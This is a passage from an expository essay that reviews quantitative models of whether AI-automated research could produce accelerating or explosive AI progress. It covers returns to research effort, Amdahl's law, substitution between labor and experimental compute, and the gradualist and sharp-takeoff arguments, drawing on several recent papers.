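Davidson and Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, based on computer vision. If λ is 1, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last when r is 0.4, and about 60 percent as long when r is 3.6. A reader on LessWrong objected that people would mistake the formal presentation of these estimates for evidence about what will happen. The objection has some force, because the probabilities are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, but the calculation is still useful for showing what follows from those guesses.

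### What the estimates leave out

Computing power grew at the same time as the research workforce, so some of the progress that these studies credit to researchers may be due to chips. Ho and Whitfill's second method, which uses figures for OpenAI in place of paper counts, shows how much this matters. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold. They assume that training efficiency rose about threefold a year over the same period.

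If staff are the only input, these figures give an r of about 1.3. But Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending, and they give it the same two-thirds weight in research effort. By that measure, effort grew faster than staff, and r is about 0.96. Whether the company was above or below the threshold in these years therefore depends on whether computing power counts as an input.

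Chan and colleagues accept that growth in computing power probably biases estimates of r upward. Some improvements also work much better in large models than in small ones, so researchers might not have found them, or gained much from them, without bigger training runs.

The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort, and the error could be in either direction. Because only the growth rate of E enters the formula, missing some of the relevant researchers affects the answer only if the share missed changes over time. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which language models use but which came largely from work on computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out the people who developed the technique. Including every computer vision paper would be no better, since most have nothing to do with language models.

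Ho and Whitfill suspect that their OpenAI figures have a similar gap, because the company builds on academic research. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies. If so, including the academic inputs would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r.

Researchers disagree just as much about how fast software has improved. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for leading models that range from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year, although the lowest covers only the main phase of training and the highest covers the whole development process. They estimate that staff numbers grow two- to threefold a year. Even if staff are the only input, these ranges give values of r from 0.8 to 3.3.

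A more basic problem is that the estimates mostly measure training efficiency, and no one knows how much training efficiency adds to an AI workforce. It could add less than the equation assumes, or more if many weak researchers can't replace a strong one.

The result is sensitive to how much a doubling of training efficiency raises the AI workforce's productivity. If it raises productivity by only 50 percent, instead of doubling it, progress accelerates only if r is above about 1.7. The value of 1.39 in the worked example would then produce a fizzle, while Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models would still be above the threshold. If a doubling of efficiency tripled the workforce's productivity, an r of 0.7 would be enough.

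Tadepalli avoids part of this problem by relying mainly on inference efficiency, which directly determines how many AI researchers a company can run. The main evidence is the falling price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the computing power needed to reach a given score fell about 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Because this estimate covers few models and a short period, Tadepalli pools it with three estimates based on training, and concludes that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.07, very close to the threshold, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

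In Tadepalli's simulations, r for efficiency was above 1 in only 56 percent of runs. This is the estimate that best fits the question of how fast an AI workforce would grow. Its value of 1.07 is lower than Ho and Whitfill's 1.89, but the difference is weak evidence of a real gap because each value lies within the other's interval. Still, Tadepalli's result weakens the case for assuming by default that r is well above 1.

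Finally, r can't stay above 1 forever. There must be some limit to what AI can do with a fixed amount of hardware, and at that limit r is 0, because further research achieves nothing. If r starts falling early, the acceleration may be small. Suppose the difference between λ and β starts at 0.39, as in the worked example, but drops by 0.1 with every doubling. Progress speeds up for about 15 months, reaches roughly twice its initial pace and then begins to slow. An initial r above 1 is therefore enough to predict acceleration, but not an explosion.

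Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think that the limit lies just above the first systems that can replace human researchers. Humans are unlikely to be the most intelligent beings possible, since they were only the first on Earth intelligent enough to do science. Developers will also probably train those first systems with far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. These are good reasons to expect large improvements, but they don't establish that r will stay above 1 while developers make them. Eth and Davidson add that r is more likely to be above 1 if full automation comes soon, because human researchers will have used up fewer of the easier ideas by then.

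## Partial automation and the tasks left to people

The calculations so far have assumed that AI systems do all the research. Companies are unlikely to automate all of it at once. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, already writes most of the company's code, but people still decide which problems are worth working on. Progress might start to accelerate before AI can do the whole job, once it can, or only some time afterwards. The timing depends on how much the tasks left to people slow down the rest of the research.

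### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl described a limit on what a computer gains from extra processors. They speed up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time, and the rest takes as long as before. The same arithmetic applies to a research project. If AI does a share p of the work, and does it s times as fast as people, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

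Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI takes over 90 days' worth of the work. If AI does its part instantly, people still need ten days for the rest, so the speed-up is tenfold. If AI is only ten times as fast as people, its part takes nine days, the whole project takes 19, and the speed-up is about 5.3.

| Share of the work that AI does | AI 10 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast | AI instantaneous |
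|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |

The effects of partial automation can be used to support both sides of the debate over whether human-level AI research ability would trigger recursive self-improvement. The tasks left to people limit the pace of research for a long time, because AI that takes over half the work can at most double it. But if AI is 1,000 times as fast as people, handing over the last 1 percent of the work makes research another 11 times faster.

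Automating the last 1 percent of tasks produces a large jump in speed only if AI is by then much faster than people. If AI is ten times as fast, this step raises the speed-up only from 9.2 to 10. A large jump also requires AI to take over the last tasks all at once. If the human share falls gradually from 10 percent to 1 percent and then to 0.1 percent, the pace of research rises gradually too, and much of the acceleration comes before parity.

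AI can lift the limit that the last human tasks place on the speed of research by doing them as well as people do, but faster. If it works 30 times as fast, those tasks take a thirtieth of the time.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a LessWrong post, used Amdahl's law to question *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the author admitted misreading what the scenario meant by a "superhuman AI researcher". An AI that can do every research task leaves no human task for the law to apply to. The author still found the scenario's very high speed-ups hard to accept, but acknowledged that this might be a failure of intuition.

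### When the mix of work can change

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of tasks, but researchers can change the mix, using extra work of one kind to partly make up for a shortage of another. If a team spends half its time choosing experiments and half writing the code for them, making the coding instantaneous would at most double the team's speed under Amdahl's law. But the team could also spend less time on each choice and try ten ideas where it used to debate which one to try.

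Economists measure how easily this happens with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At 0, one kind of work can't replace another at all. Tadepalli's model gives the maximum speed-up when AI labor is unlimited:

maximum speed-up = (1 / human share of the work)^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0, this is Amdahl's law, and automating 90 percent of the work gives a tenfold limit. The limit rises to a hundredfold with σ at 0.5, and to about 370-fold at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value. Small differences in σ therefore change the limit a lot, and nobody has measured σ well for research tasks. Tadepalli took 0.61 from a model of AI's effect on the whole economy and allowed a range from 0 to 0.83.

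*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points to another reply to Amdahl, John Gustafson's 1988 observation that people who get a faster computer often take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. Something similar happens with AI. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude made more than 800 fixes in one month to reduce a class of software errors, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. But the company had been willing to leave those errors alone, so fixing them was presumably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's usual work.

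Automating some tasks can also increase the work left to people. At Anthropic, AI now writes so much code that human review has become a new bottleneck. A company can reduce this work by automating some of the review, as Anthropic has done.

### Could acceleration start before parity?

In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the research, but progress can keep accelerating if their share shrinks fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

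Tadepalli estimated how fast the share of work left to people shrinks, using METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. Since 2023, the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimated that each doubling would let AI do about 60 percent of the work that previously only people could do. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power, which the estimate holds fixed. Software progress alone would cut the human share by roughly two thirds a year, for example from 10 percent of the work to about 3 percent.

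With σ at 0.61, that raises the limit on research effort about 20-fold a year. To keep progress steady in recent years, laboratories have had to increase their research staff only about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio of the two growth rates is 3.45 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22). If the ratio is above 1, the tasks left to people don't prevent acceleration. Even with σ at 0, where Amdahl's law holds exactly, Tadepalli's other central values give a ratio of about 1.35.

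AI labor must also become cheaper fast enough, and the evidence for that is weaker. Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. In another 37 percent, the human share shrank fast enough but efficiency grew too slowly. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, since the data are noisy and come from past AI development.

The estimate for human tasks is also less reliable because the model measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. If much of the remaining work is quick for an expert but hard for AI, as choosing a good experiment may be, the human share will shrink more slowly than the model predicts as time horizons grow.

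A separate model by Davidson and three economists, which covers both hardware and software research, also allows an explosion before full automation. Chan and colleagues cite it as indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough, but they add that nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will slow progress.

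Davidson had long expected the transition to automated work to start gradually, but thought it could still finish very quickly. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures the transition from the point when AI can do 20 percent of the world's cognitive work to the point when it can do all of it. Davidson gave even odds that this would take less than three years, and about a 25 percent chance that it would take less than one, but called these numbers far from robust. AI research would probably be automated earlier than the rest of the economy, so automated research would already be speeding up AI progress during the transition.

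### How strong is the feedback loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues propose a test for whether acceleration has begun that doesn't require determining what share of research AI does. They trace a small improvement through the feedback loop and calculate how large it is after one full pass. Their main calculation leaves out the slower feedback in which AI revenue pays for more chips.

Start with a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency. It has three effects, one after another:

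- Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, by a percent.
- Each 1 percent of extra capability adds b percent to research effort, which here combines the work of people, AI systems and computing power.
- Each 1 percent of extra research effort makes efficiency improve λ percent faster.

The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities, λ × a × b. If any of them is zero, the loop is broken, however large the others are. For example, if AI gets better only at tasks researchers don't need, it adds nothing to research effort, so b is zero.

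As under full automation, the rise in efficiency also changes the speed of improvement directly, by 1 − β percent, and progress accelerates if the two effects add up to more than 1:

(1 − β) + λab > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β turns this into a condition on r, the returns to research effort:

r × a × b > 1

The earlier calculations for full automation assumed that doubling efficiency doubled the AI workforce. In that case, a × b equals 1 and the condition is that r exceeds 1. The more general condition also applies when people still do much of the research.

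For r, Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Comparing models' scores with the computing power used to train them gives *a* = 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.

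That leaves b, the extra research effort from each additional point. With r at 1 and a at 6.5, b must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by at least about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 percent more productive.

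To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI made no difference to productivity then, and that it now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as the staff themselves estimated in a survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The strength of the loop is then:

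1 × 6.5 × 0.09 ≈ 0.59

This is well below 1. Doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about 50 percent, short of the 100 percent needed to reach the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress has not yet reached that point, although they think the loop is getting stronger. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains fall short but think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

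### How much would it take to change the answer?

The result could easily be wrong, because changing any one of several uncertain inputs can move it a long way.

| Change to the calculation | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.59 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, not threefold | 0.49 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.2 |
| Researchers' work makes up a third of research effort | 0.2 |
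| Half of the fourfold gain came with the last four ECI points | 1.2 |

Published growth rates for leading models range from 2.5-fold to tenfold, and the tenfold rate alone would put the loop above the threshold. Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold, which would weaken the loop. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

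The fourfold gain in productivity is the least certain number. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. The survey measured how much more the staff get done, but research also needs computing power. If researchers' work counts for only a third of research effort, in line with their share of the cost, making them four times as productive raises total research effort much less than fourfold.

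The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year. Acceleration depends on the gain from the next point, which has probably been rising, since autonomous agents help researchers far more than early chatbots did. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain per point would still be 9 percent, but each of the last four points would have added 19 percent, well above the threshold.

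The value of 6.5 for a comes from how capability rises with computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect. But some algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs, so better algorithms might add less capability than this assumption implies when the stock of chips is fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate b without a survey. It equals the share of research spending used to run AI systems, multiplied by the value of making those systems more capable relative to running more of them. In data from 2023, that relative value was 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the threshold, a company would then have to spend between half and nearly all of its research budget on running AI researchers. No company publishes its current share. The estimate suggests that acceleration would start only once AI supplied most of the research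 effort, though the data are too old to give much confidence in this.

Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and describe it as a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is most useful for showing what to measure. A company that recorded how much each new model added to its research output could replace the weakest number with a measured one.

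### Spurts and narrow gains

Even if the loop passes the threshold, the acceleration might not last or spread. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways a real speed-up could still be limited.

In a growth spurt, AI improves some algorithms and not others. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each cost $50 million. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Another tenfold improvement brings it down to only $50.5 million. Even if progress on the first process is accelerating, overall efficiency can't more than double unless the second process improves too.

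Some algorithms are close to their limits. If code already runs at 50 percent of a chip's theoretical maximum performance, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve a lot.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks where it can check its results with little compute, such as making a trained model run faster. They expect it to help less with the basic design of a model, where a proper test may require a large training run.

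A METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT suggests how such a spurt might end. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars in a run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1 percent of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The test covered one task, and the agents' results came from a single run, so a newer model might get much further before it stalls.

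In a narrow acceleration, AI gets better rapidly at AI research but more slowly at other work. This is possible because the feedback loop requires only the abilities that improve algorithms. AI could surpass human researchers at optimizing code while its ability to run a business or treat patients grew at about the old pace, perhaps because those skills depend on data that companies can't easily collect. Broad abilities accelerate only if better algorithms keep improving them. If algorithmic progress doubles in pace but each improvement adds half as much to broad ability, broad ability grows no faster.

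A narrow acceleration would still affect the world outside the laboratory, because the skills involved probably include much of mathematics and programming. It might also broaden. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that, while trying to raise benchmark scores, discovers how to make models learn from very few examples as they work. Such models could then learn the skills that the acceleration had not improved.

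### The gradualist case

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, expects AI to become central to its own development without causing an intelligence explosion. Lambert calls the process lossy because some of each gain is lost to friction, so progress looks more linear than exponential in retrospect.

Part of the friction comes from how narrow the automated work is. Agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Lambert estimates that in the later stages of training, more than 90 percent of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially in doing so without damaging the model's other abilities. Lambert was a doctoral student during the excitement over AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of AI models, and says it never changed the researcher's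 job. Language models should do more than AutoML did, but Lambert doesn't think they will do enough to replace top researchers any time soon.

Coordination is another source of friction. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents. Some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but very few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem, because similar models tend to propose similar things. Another source of friction, which Lambert regards as minor, is that people will keep deciding which projects get computing power, since no company is likely to hand over billions of dollars' worth of it to an unsupervised system.

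In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AI will transform the economy and society slowly, "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in *Lab vs. Life*). They still consider AI important, comparing it to the industrial revolution, but they expect its effects to take time because people have to build products around a new technology, adopt them and then reorganize their work. When factories first got electricity, owners swapped their steam engines for electric ones and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had rearranged the factories around the assembly line.

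Narayanan applied the argument to recursive self-improvement in a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Narayanan accepts that a company may soon build an AI that builds its own successor, but thinks this description could cover very different achievements. At one extreme, a model proposes thousands of small changes, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work. Narayanan regards this as a grander version of AutoML. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide.

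Narayanan expects something closer to the first, because AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can check. Self-improvement could greatly increase speed and efficiency, which are easy to check, but nobody knows how to test creativity well. Narayanan's team also found that over about two years, AI agents became much more accurate, but their reliability, which includes giving consistent results and recognizing their own mistakes, rose by only five or ten percentage points. Companies have to keep people supervising agents that fail unpredictably.

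Software engineering shows how much of a job can remain after part of it is automated. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result, and both may be growing as code becomes easier to produce. By Amdahl's law, removing a third of the work makes the whole job only 1.5 times as fast.

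Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on adoption is a good reason to expect AI to affect the wider economy slowly, but a weak reason to expect slow progress inside an AI laboratory. A laboratory that improves its own research tools can use them itself, without waiting decades for other industries to reorganize. The argument about tasks that computers can't check is more relevant to the feedback loop, since choosing research directions is one of those tasks.

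*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents worked on the questions behind unpublished research papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could build and run experiments, but they didn't recognize when an approach had failed and they needed to start again.

### Replies from those who expect a sharp change

In Anthropic's report, Favaro and Clark answer that choosing directions is a smaller obstacle than it seems. They argue that AI advances mostly through making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and rarely through flashes of genius. AI already does much of this iterative work well. They conclude that even if Claude never learned to choose good research problems, progress would still accelerate in a compounding way, because people could spend nearly all their time choosing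 problems while Claude did the rest.

The first part of this argument is persuasive, but Amdahl's law counts against the conclusion. If choosing directions is 5 percent of the work and always stays with people, automating the rest can make research at most 20 times as fast. For the acceleration to compound, the human share has to keep shrinking. Favaro and Clark answer this better by suggesting that research judgment may be one more skill that models lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes.

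*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, another post on LessWrong, argues that full automation would bring a large jump even if experiments remained a constraint. It compares an ordinary AI company with two imaginary ones: SlowCorp, whose staff are much slower and less able, and AutomatedCorp, which has 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human researcher and 50 times as fast. If SlowCorp would fall far behind the ordinary company, the ordinary company should fall at least as far behind AutomatedCorp. Chan and colleagues reason similarly about a laboratory with a tenth of its researchers. The post puts the speed-up at 10-fold or more, with a best guess of about 20-fold.

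The comparison fairly challenges anyone who thinks slow staff would cripple a laboratory but fast staff would hardly help it. It isn't conclusive, because extra speed could be worth less once staff spend most of their time waiting for experiments. The post also assumes AI that can already do everything, so it supports a large jump between today's companies and fully automated ones but doesn't show how much of that jump would come before parity.

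Others think the remaining human tasks won't last long enough to matter. Salvaggio quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as an example. Patel predicted in November 2026 that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months and the best experts in every field by 2030 or sooner. If he is right, the period of partial automation is almost over.

Professional forecasters were more cautious when METR surveyed them in 2025 about whether AI progress would triple in speed, fitting six years of advances into two. Experts put the chance of this happening by 2029 at 20 percent, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, put it at 8 percent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters raised their estimate to only 18 percent for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

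## Computing power for experiments as a limit

Even if AI takes over every research task that people still do, research will need chips to run experiments. Nobody can reliably work out in advance whether a change to a neural network will improve it, so researchers have to train models with the change to find out. A laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers and the same chips would think of far more ideas than it could test. How much faster it progressed would depend on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments.

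### Why small experiments can mislead

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that tests on very small models don't always give the right answer. If they did, testing would hardly slow anyone down. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues studied which inventions had made the training of language models more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain that an earlier study put at 22,000-fold. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, removed or replaced its modern features one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most features made less than a twofold difference. All of them combined, plus the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, accounted for only about an eightfold gain.

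Most of the missing gains seem to appear only in larger models. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, the LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They extended the trend to estimate that switching from LSTMs to transformers gave an efficiency gain of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's models and about 350-fold at the scale of 2023's. They estimate that all the improvements together gave a 3,360-fold gain at 2023's scale but only about 20-fold for very small training runs. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain comes from two changes that become more valuable as models grow.

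One of those changes was the transformer. The other corrected a mistake that came partly from small experiments. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with extra computing power use most of it for a larger model and the rest for more training text. A 2022 study found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The two approaches performed almost equally well at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, and the difference became important only in much larger models. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that, by 2023, developers who had followed the earlier advice would have needed 3.7 times as much computing power for the same performance.

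These numbers are uncertain because they are extrapolated far beyond the largest transformer in the experiments, which had 29 million parameters. A small error in how fast LSTMs improve with size would change the totals a lot. The study also left out improvements in training data and everything invented after 2023. But the basic finding is a problem for a laboratory with many researchers and few chips, because some of its best ideas would look unremarkable in small tests, and a few might even make small models worse.

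### How far can thought replace experiments?

Economists combine research labor, L, and experimental compute, K, into a single quantity of research effort, F:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. If σ is 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), so extra labor always helps, though each addition helps less than the last. If σ is above 1, labor replaces compute so easily that a shortage of chips never stops progress from speeding up.

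Suppose labor and compute have equal weights and both start at 1. Compute then stays fixed while labor grows 1,000-fold:

- σ = 0.5: F = 1 / (½ + ½ × 1/1,000) ≈ 2
- σ = 1: F = √1,000 ≈ 32
- σ = 2: F = (½ + ½ × √1,000)² ≈ 266

The same thousandfold workforce could therefore double research effort or multiply it by several hundred.

| σ | Twice the labor | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labor |
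|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 10 | about 30 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

(For the same σ, these ceilings are lower than the ones for tasks left to people. When AI takes over some tasks, people can move to the others, but a laboratory's experimental chips are already running experiments.)

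Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what happens if AI research resembles the rest of the economy. One estimate of σ between labor and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. At that value, AI software could never improve more than five or six times as fast as it does now, no matter how many AI researchers there were or how brilliant they became. The speedup would also be temporary, and if λ and β are both 1, growth would return to its original rate once software had become about five times as efficient.

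Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research. Economists usually estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labor to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher because companies reorganize their work to use whatever has become plentiful. Fast AI researchers might do this within weeks. The economic data also cover changes in the number of workers but not in how clever they are.

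These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't supply a better one. Drawing on conversations with AI researchers, Forethought judges a maximum speed-up below ten implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and therefore puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. It adds that the exact value within this range matters little in the early stages, but by its own formula, a workforce a thousand times larger would raise research effort tenfold at the low end and 32-fold at the high end.

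Whether progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips also depends on σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for three cases, assuming that AI systems can do all the work of human researchers:

- If σ is above 1, the returns to research effort, r, must exceed 1, just as when compute is no constraint.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labor's weight must exceed 1. With equal weights, r must be above 2.
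- If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, since it would mean human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. The middle case is also hard to satisfy. If compute has the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave it, r would have to exceed 3, well above any of their central estimates.

### Two estimates from the same data

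Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ for AI research. Their data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The method relies on how a company responds to prices. If salaries rise relative to the cost of computing, a company that wants research done as cheaply as possible will use more compute per researcher. The easier it is to replace people with chips, the bigger the shift:

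ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

If the relative wage doubles and compute per researcher quadruples, for example, σ is 2.

In their baseline model, Whitfill and Wu found a σ of 2.58, which means that labor and compute replace each other easily. But experiments may have to grow with the largest models to remain informative, so they also estimated σ using the number of experiments near the size of a frontier training run that a laboratory could run, instead of raw compute. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in this model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

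A simplified example shows why the answer reverses. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, laboratories use six times as much compute per researcher, and frontier training runs also become six times as large. If the input is raw compute, laboratories bought six times as much per researcher when its relative price halved, which implies a σ of about 2.58. If the input is frontier experiments, each one now costs three times as much relative to wages (6 × ½), yet laboratories still buy the same number per researcher. They haven't replaced any experiments with labor, so σ is 0.

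The data can't show which measure is right, and they include no figures for research compute over time. Whitfill and Wu instead assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of frontier experiments a laboratory could run never changes, so the second estimate depends only on changes in staff numbers. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed.

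The baseline result is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. σ stayed above 1 when Whitfill and Wu left out 2024 or included only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, but it fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe this as qualitatively similar to the main result, although it is below 1, the threshold that determines whether progress can keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

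### How much compute do experiments use?

Laboratories spend far more on experiments than on the training runs that produce their products. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and only about a tenth of that went to the final training of models it released. Denain and Wu later found a similar pattern at Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their accounts in order to sell shares. Final runs accounted for about 12 percent of research computing costs at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, in twelve-month periods that ended during 2025.

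The other 90 percent of OpenAI's spending paid for testing ideas, but also for generating artificial training data and training models the company never released. These are shares of money, not of computation, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because jobs fail or wait for someone to fix them. Still, a ratio of nine to one is hard to reconcile with the one to three that Whitfill and Wu assumed. Their estimates would be the same with any constant ratio, but the disagreement suggests that no one can measure this input well.

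Newer figures show that total computing power is growing quickly, but they don't separate experiments from final training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, about 17 times as many as two years earlier. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power for research and training in 2025, a smaller share than the year before. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion of its roughly $9.7 billion in total expenses on training models in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. The way a laboratory divides its computing power can also change within months, as it did when OpenAI increased the share of its research compute used for AI coding a hundredfold.

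Compute's large share of research spending shows that experiments are valuable today, but it doesn't determine σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. If a laboratory spends its research budget well and puts two thirds of it into compute, 1 percent more compute should add about two thirds of a percent to its research effort, whether σ is 0.5 or 2. The two values give very different results only when labor becomes far more plentiful than compute.

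### Ways around the limit

AI researchers might learn more from small runs. In 2024, OpenAI's experimental budget could have paid for its final training runs nine more times, or for about 900 runs at a hundredth of that cost. If researchers could predict a method's full-scale performance from tests at a thousandth of the size, the laboratory could try thousands of methods. Whitfill and Wu's model allows for this, but a one-time improvement wouldn't change their condition for lasting acceleration. To keep up with an AI workforce that kept doubling, researchers would have to keep halving the size of the runs they need to learn the same amount.

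The history that Gundlach and colleagues describe partly supports this reply. Their own experiments used tiny models but compared the two designs at many sizes, which was enough to show that the transformer's advantage grows with size. Later researchers traced part of Kaplan's error to avoidable choices, such as leaving some of a model's parameters out of the count, so more careful analysis could have prevented some of the loss. But nobody can be sure in advance that a trend in small models will continue in larger ones, so a laboratory would probably still want a large test before using a new method in its biggest training run.

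Experiments also need less compute as algorithms improve. Forethought argues that progress is limited by the number of experiments, not the amount of compute. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, a laboratory can use the same compute to run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability and twice as many AI researchers. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. Progress then accelerates whenever r is above 1, and compute for experiments is no longer a bottleneck.

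More efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more useful experiments on the same chips only if experiments of the old size remain informative. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for one final run and ten experiments, each a tenth as large. After efficiency doubles, it could run 20 of the old experiments. But the final run, on the same chips, now achieves what once took twice the compute. If an experiment has to be a tenth as large as the final run to be useful, each experiment must also achieve what once took twice the compute, so the laboratory can still run only ten. Whitfill and Wu make this point, and Chan and colleagues repeat it as a reason why better algorithms may not remove the bottleneck on their own.

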